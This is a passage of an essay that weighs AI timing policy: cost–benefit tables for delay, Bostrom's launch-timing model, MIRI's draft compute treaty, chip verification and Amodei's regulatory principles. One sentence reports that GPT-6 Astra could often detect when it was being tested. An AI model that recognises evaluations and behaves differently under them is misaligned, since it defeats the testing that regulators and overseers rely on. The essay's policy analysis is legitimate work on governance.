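Suppose everything at stake is worth 100, and a year's delay loses 0.5 in benefits. If the year's safety work lowers the chance of losing everything by 1 percentage point, waiting gains 1, for a net gain of about 0.5. If the chance falls by only 0.3 points, waiting produces a net loss of about 0.2. Waiting breaks even at 0.5 points. The table shows the results for other values of both assumptions.

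| Effect of a year's delay on the risk | Delay costs 0.1 | Delay costs 0.5 | Delay costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1 point | +0.9 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Falls by 0.3 points | +0.2 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| Rises by 0.3 points | −0.4 | −0.8 | −2.3 |

Whether to wait hardly depends on the size of the total risk. It depends on how much of that risk a delay would remove, compared with the harm the delay would do. Someone who puts the risk at 50% should still hurry if waiting wouldn't reduce it. If the risk is only 3%, waiting a year is still worthwhile if it would remove a third of the risk, or 1 percentage point, and do harm equivalent to 0.5 points.

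Delay can also raise the risk, as in the bottom row. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists several ways this could happen. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, causing AI to advance explosively when the pause ended.

A company can sometimes pause for safety work without delaying AI much overall. If Anthropic's six-week wait postpones dangerous AI by only about three days, as the AI Futures Project estimated, the world loses about three days of benefits and still gets whatever the company learns in six weeks.

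How much is lost by delaying AI depends on whose benefits count. By Bostrom's figure, 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. If AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay would mean the deaths of about 0.75% of the people alive today. If future generations count equally and humanity could last a million years, a year's delay loses about a millionth of what is at stake, so almost any reduction in risk justifies waiting.

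Drago doubts that most people would receive the benefits. He quotes Barnett's own earlier estimate of a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and asks how people without wages would pay for longer lives. Mechanize answers that governments already redistribute huge amounts of income. Drago replies that governments look after people partly because they need their work, and that many oil-rich states, which depend less on their citizens' work, treat them badly. Someone who expects only a small share of the gains might put the loss from delay at 0.1 instead of 0.5, and would then favour waiting even if the risk fell by only 0.3 points a year.

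Borretti goes further and expects superintelligent machines to destroy humanity as carelessly as a stray shell destroys an ant colony. On that view, delay has no downside, and each extra year is a gain even if safety research achieves nothing. But Borretti's argument depends on the claim that no law or institution could protect people who had become economically useless, and the evidence doesn't justify nearly that much confidence.

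### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom's paper is the most careful recent case for moving fairly quickly. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately would therefore raise their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since even a 3% chance of living 1,400 more years averages out to 42 years.

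The 97% figure comes from comparing a launch now with no launch ever. If superintelligence is inevitable, "never" isn't an option, so the figure doesn't help us decide when to build it. To address that question, Bostrom calculates the best delay when safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The table gives some of his results for the simplest version of this calculation.

| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
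|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays come when safety work moves at a moderate speed, because waiting achieves little when the work is very slow and a short wait is enough when it is very fast.

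The results depend on what people value. With a starting risk of 20% and a yearly reduction of 10%, the best delay is 8 months. It rises to 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3% a year, but falls to zero if life after superintelligence is also twice as good. It goes back up to 1.1 years if each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before. The old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy.

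The simple model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes 2 percentage points of risk. In the model, deaths cancel almost all of that gain (2.5% of an 80% chance of success is also 2 points). At the actual death rate, they would cancel only about 0.6 points, and it would be worth waiting several years instead of eight months. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so the error matters less for long delays.

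In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although much of Bostrom's earlier work was about future generations. Haggstrom also thinks that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of extinction in return for a thousand-year life. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom has a partial answer, having said in a discussion of his own paper that he wouldn't endorse its viewpoint all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view.

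The objection about consent remains, and it matters because the people deciding may not share everyone else's interests. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher one.

Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to go fastest once a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their work. In many of his scenarios, developers should reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. This is a better argument for building AI sooner than anything in Mechanize's essay, and it doesn't assume that AI is inevitable.

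The argument for building AI sooner assumes that somebody can pause at the end. The leading company could use up its lead, which Bostrom finds relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts that lead at a few months and accepts that fierce competition leaves less room for such a pause. If the United States and China were level, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. Without some such arrangement, building AI sooner only brings forward the moment when nobody can slow down. The stronger the competition that makes AI inevitable, the harder that arrangement will be to reach.

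## Which policies does each claim support?

None of the three claims is enough to decide what anyone should do, because each is a forecast. The decision also depends on what a policy would change and whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. Yet people defend or dismiss many policies, including Bostrom's pause just before full deployment, on the ground that AI is coming anyway.

The table covers eight policies. "For" means someone who came to believe the claim, without changing any other belief, would have more reason to favour the policy, and "against" means they would have less. The last column gives something else that has to be true for the policy to be a good idea.

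| Policy | Research claim | Investment claim | Adoption claim | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new regulation | Both ways | Mostly against | Both ways | Rules would do more harm than good |
| Racing to stay ahead | Weakly against | Weakly for | No bearing | A short lead brings a lasting benefit |
| A pause by one company or country | Against | Against | No bearing | The time gained is useful even though rivals continue |
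| An agreed limit on frontier training | Against in the long run | For | No bearing | Each side can catch the other cheating in time |
| Chip export controls | For at first, against later | For | No bearing | The rival can't soon make its own chips, and somebody uses the time well |
| Safety and defensive research | For | For | For | It makes AI safer faster than it makes AI more capable |
| Rules on deployment | For | For | Both ways | Regulators can reach the people who use the AI |
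| Taxes, income support or retraining | No bearing | No bearing | For | Workers' losses are serious, and others should share them |

### Leaving companies alone, racing and rules on use

If the research claim is true, a ban by one country looks less useful, but rules about how people use AI look more useful, because there will surely be AI to regulate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and calls for a regulator that can block unsafe ones. Somebody would surely have built an aeroplane without the Wright brothers, but that didn't determine how many planes would crash.

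The investment claim mostly supports regulating AI companies. If each company skips precautions because its rivals do, only a rule that binds all of them will change that. Rivalry is a reason not to regulate only if the rules would hold back a country's own companies but not foreign ones, and if this would do more harm than the precautions would do good.

The research claim gives little support for racing to stay ahead. If followers can soon match whatever the leader does, a lead is worth less, and Chinese developers are only six or seven months behind. The investment claim gives some support, since a country that slows down can't count on its rivals to do the same. But such a short lead justifies a race only if it brings a lasting advantage. It might if the leader's AI improved itself so quickly that nobody could catch up, but racing would also be most dangerous in that case.

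The adoption claim gives reasons both for and against rules on deployment, such as a compulsory test before release. Firms under pressure to use AI are more likely to use it carelessly, but they also have more reason to evade the rules. ChinaTalk suggests that making companies hold finished models back for safety tests would not lose the United States its lead, a common worry about such rules. Suppose Chinese companies gain about six months by learning from American models. If American companies release each model six months later, Chinese companies must wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap may hardly change. The American companies would lose some revenue in the meantime.

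Safety and defensive research is the only policy in the table that all three claims support, because preparation is less likely to go to waste if AI is sure to come and spread. This research may still not be enough. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect a period in which AI can attack important computer systems before anyone has secured them all. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, still favour work to help society withstand and recover from disruption. They chose measures that would be cheap or useful even if automating AI research turned out to pose little danger.

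### Does the research claim defeat a ban?

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, AI that someone could easily modify to do so, or AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition is broad enough to include what most people call AGI. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set up rules and a review process for models. A company that broke the law would face "the corporate death penalty", which usually means a court dissolves it, and a person would face up to 20 years in prison. When Amodei proposed slower development in November, Casar replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according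 to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

The history of invention suggests that somebody will replace an important inventor who drops out, but a ban that applies to every inventor stops the replacements too. A ban's effect therefore depends on how many of the possible inventors it covers. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might delay AI development by about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might delay it by a couple of years. The bill by Sanders and Casar would directly bind only people and companies under American law, although it would make a worldwide ban an aim of American foreign policy.

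If frontier training needs rare chips, governments can enforce a ban on it without controlling what people know. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A researcher with the right idea and no chips can't do much with it. A defender of the research claim can reply that ideas cross borders and that thousands of papers on AI are already public, which would be decisive if anyone could train a frontier model on a laptop.

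Scher and colleagues at the research institute MIRI have drafted a treaty between the United States and China that relies on this. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would require monitoring of any training run above 10²² operations and ban any above 10²⁴. It would limit further training of an existing model to 10²³ operations. These limits are low enough that nobody could legally retrain DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, although people could keep using the models they already have. Owners of any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would also have to move it to a monitored site.

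Suppose an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Sixteen of them, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring, would pass 10²² operations in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴.

Better methods would weaken these limits. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, then after three years 16 chips could do in about ten weeks what takes them five years now. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would have to look for single chips and, eventually, ordinary home computers.

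The research claim counts against a ban here, since a violator needs fewer chips as knowledge accumulates. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research on more efficient training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They think at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they would monitor these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The limits could stay effective longer than the arithmetic suggests if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable improvements help mainly at large scale, because small clusters would then gain less from them.

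AI systems that do research create a newer difficulty. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that once someone had trained a system that could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people ran it as well as how they trained new ones. METR has since found that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic, so a treaty written today would probably need some controls on running AI systems.

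Chip export controls rely on the same scarcity. In November, Amodei asked Congress to tighten them and to block remote access from China to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anyone who expects the controls to slow China down can't also argue that AI has no chokepoint.

In the long run, though, export controls may undermine an agreed limit. A country that can't buy chips has a strong reason to make its own, and outsiders would find those harder to track. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers controls that members of an agreement would jointly impose on other countries, but finds that these would be hard to sustain if one member decided to break the agreement.

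### Does the investment claim defeat all restraint?

The investment claim describes what companies and states do under their present incentives, which laws and treaties can change. If every company has to wait, none loses ground to the others by waiting. The claim therefore supports restraint that binds all parties, but counts against restraint by only one.

Amodei uses it in this way. He argues that a single company that goes back on its voluntary promises can endanger the public. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his conclusion: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." His November essay outlines a law based on five principles, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) lists in some detail:

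1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test the models, and the government can block training or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with the access of an employee.
4. A company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones.
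5. An agency decides which capabilities require which safeguards, and blocks models that have the capabilities without the safeguards.

In June, Amodei asked only for a power to block deployment. The November outline extends that power to training and internal use. This matters if rivalry is the problem, because a company can get ahead by using a model for research without releasing it.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, had already answered Amodei's September essay by telling Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that the two companies are the frontier and could simply "agree not to build" superintelligence. He added that they should stop pretending they need anyone's permission or a suspension of antitrust law.

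Either company could slow down alone, but the investment claim counts against that kind of restraint. As Rodriguez notes, a rival can use every week of the delay to win over customers, investors and researchers. A joint slowdown would avoid this problem but create a legal one. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that such a deal could look like an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. The agreement Sacks recommends is therefore risky without the government help he tells the companies to stop asking for.

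Sacks thinks product liability, rather than a system of approvals, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability makes a company pay for harm its products cause, so it too is a law that changes incentives. Sacks and Amodei disagree about which laws are needed, but neither thinks competition makes all law useless.

Liability works badly for disasters that cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. It therefore has a tenth of the incentive it should have to be careful. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and in a passage thezvi quotes, he says obeying the new rules should not protect a company from being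 sued.

In November, Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to keep out small ones. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big companies can absorb the fixed costs but the many small firms that customise models cannot. This is a reasonable worry. If complying costs $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1% of its revenue, and a start-up with revenue of $40 million spends half.

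A law can avoid most of this by covering only frontier models, but legislators then have to keep raising the threshold. The training compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a fixed threshold that only the largest training run exceeds today would, in two years, also cover runs about a sixteenth the size of the largest at that time. Exempting smaller models also carries a risk. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about models that anyone can download and customise, leaving few safeguards.

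The fifth principle is also hard to put into practice, because regulators would have to measure what a model can do. Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* quotes Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company. He notes that Amodei says these measures are still in development, and argues that nobody can enforce the thresholds until the measures exist. GPT-6 Astra could also often detect when people were testing it. The draft treaty avoids this problem by limiting compute, which inspectors can count, but compute is only a rough guide to danger and becomes a worse one as methods improve.

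### Governments compete too

A determinist can accept all this about companies and reply that governments are rivals too, and nobody above them can pass a law that binds them. After Trump and China had both rejected the slowdown, Alberto concluded in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that it probably wouldn't happen. Sacks likewise thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement.

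No court can fine the United States or China, so a treaty can't be enforced like a national law. But governments can change one another's incentives by offering or withholding chips, trade and information. If each government would rather wait if the other waits too, reliable evidence that the other is waiting may be enough to keep both waiting. If each would rather race while the other waits, the evidence also has to arrive early enough for others to impose a serious penalty.

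Verification therefore has to meet a deadline:

*Time to find the violation + time to respond < time to finish the forbidden training*

Suppose a government uses hidden H100s for a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft treaty's limit. The table shows how long the run would take with today's methods and with methods nine times as efficient, which assumes that efficiency triples each year for two years.

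| Hidden chips | Today's methods | Methods two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 11 months |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 1 month |
| 100,000 | 1 month | 3 days |

If inspectors and governments together need six months to find a hidden site and act, they can tolerate about 16,000 hidden chips at first but fewer than 2,000 two years later. In a hypothetical country with five million such chips, they would have to account for 99.7% of them at first and 99.96% two years later. The calculation assumes that researchers keep improving their methods, so verification would be much easier if a treaty could slow that research too.

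The draft treaty's strongest provisions are those for counting chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the few factories that make them, and intelligence agencies would use power consumption, company records and informants to find those already sold. Scher and colleagues insist on finding existing chips because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

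Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, and at first inspectors would probably need continuous physical access to them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses chips designed only for running models, but these would be convincing only if manufacturers made them bad enough at training. Inspectors would also see valuable secrets. To limit leaks, the draft treaty has inspectors look at the data in person, at the developer's secure site.

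No inspection can stop a country that breaks the agreement openly. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and cooperate with steps to keep it from building superintelligence. If it went ahead anyway, other members could impose sanctions or, in an emergency, attack the facility. These threats might deter a small country but are unlikely to deter the United States or China.

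The two countries would also run the treaty's governing council, which decides unanimously and approves short-notice inspections. Based on MIRI's description, either country could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites. Under the draft, each country's intelligence services would keep watching the other country, which partly makes up for this.

Research on verification has so far focused on the technology. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys ways to check and enforce limits on AI chips, but assesses only whether these methods are technically feasible. It leaves out the chips in consumers' computers and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which a determinist would emphasise.

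Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, so the determinist is right about the present. MIRI suggests that an alarming near miss or a surge of public support could change this quickly, and proposes reaching a treaty in stages. The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by tracking the chips within their own borders. They would then set up secure channels between officials and give each other notice of major training runs, before negotiating any limits. The White House has begun to set up a hotline with China for AI incidents, which resembles the secure channels in this plan.

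Fist and colleagues aren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they want the United States to fund verification technology now. They argue that without preparation, the kind of slowdown they would prefer will be impossible if a slowdown becomes necessary. A government that expects to need a treaty only after an accident has the same reason to start early, because it can't invent and test inspection methods in the weeks after the accident.

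### Would workers need help even if development stopped?

Stopping development would not stop adoption. Rodriguez points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could keep using today's, and businesses could keep finding new uses for them. Most employers have hardly begun to reorganise around AI, and the number of young workers in the most exposed occupations has already fallen relative to others. The adoption claim therefore supports helping workers even if governments can enforce a ban on new models, provided that the losses are serious and that others should share those losses. The second condition is a moral judgement that cannot be derived from a forecast.

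But a halt would change how much help people needed. With today's models, many people who lost their jobs could probably find others, though often for less pay. Much more capable models might leave a large part of the workforce without skills that employers would pay for. Amodei's June essay offers policies for both situations. For the first, he suggests wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job, along with tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, grants for training and better ways to match workers with employers. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he expects a significant share of workers to need long-term income support, which governments could fund by taxing the relevant companies or raising taxes on capital gains.

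The stronger the pressure to adopt AI, the more it costs to pay employers not to replace people. In the earlier example, AI that did 70% of a $60,000 job saved the employer $32,000 a year, so a tax incentive would have to be worth about that much to cancel the saving. If the worker moved to a $40,000 job, wage insurance that covered half the loss would cost $10,000 a year. But it would do nothing for someone who found no job, and Amodei wants to slow job losses partly to give society time to work out how people will find purpose.

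A tax on automation has the same weakness as a pause by one country. If one government taxes companies that replace call-centre workers, an untaxed foreign company can take over the calls. Hospitals and restaurants face much less foreign competition, so the tax would work better there. Governments could agree on a common rate, but they would again have to trust one another to collect it.

People who doubt the adoption claim could still sensibly support some kinds of help for workers as a precaution. Wage insurance pays out only when somebody takes a pay cut, so it costs relatively little if AI displaces few people. Retraining is riskier than insurance because a government has to choose the new skills in advance, and AI may be able to do the same work by the time workers are trained. A halt to development gives up the benefits of better models whether or not the danger was real.
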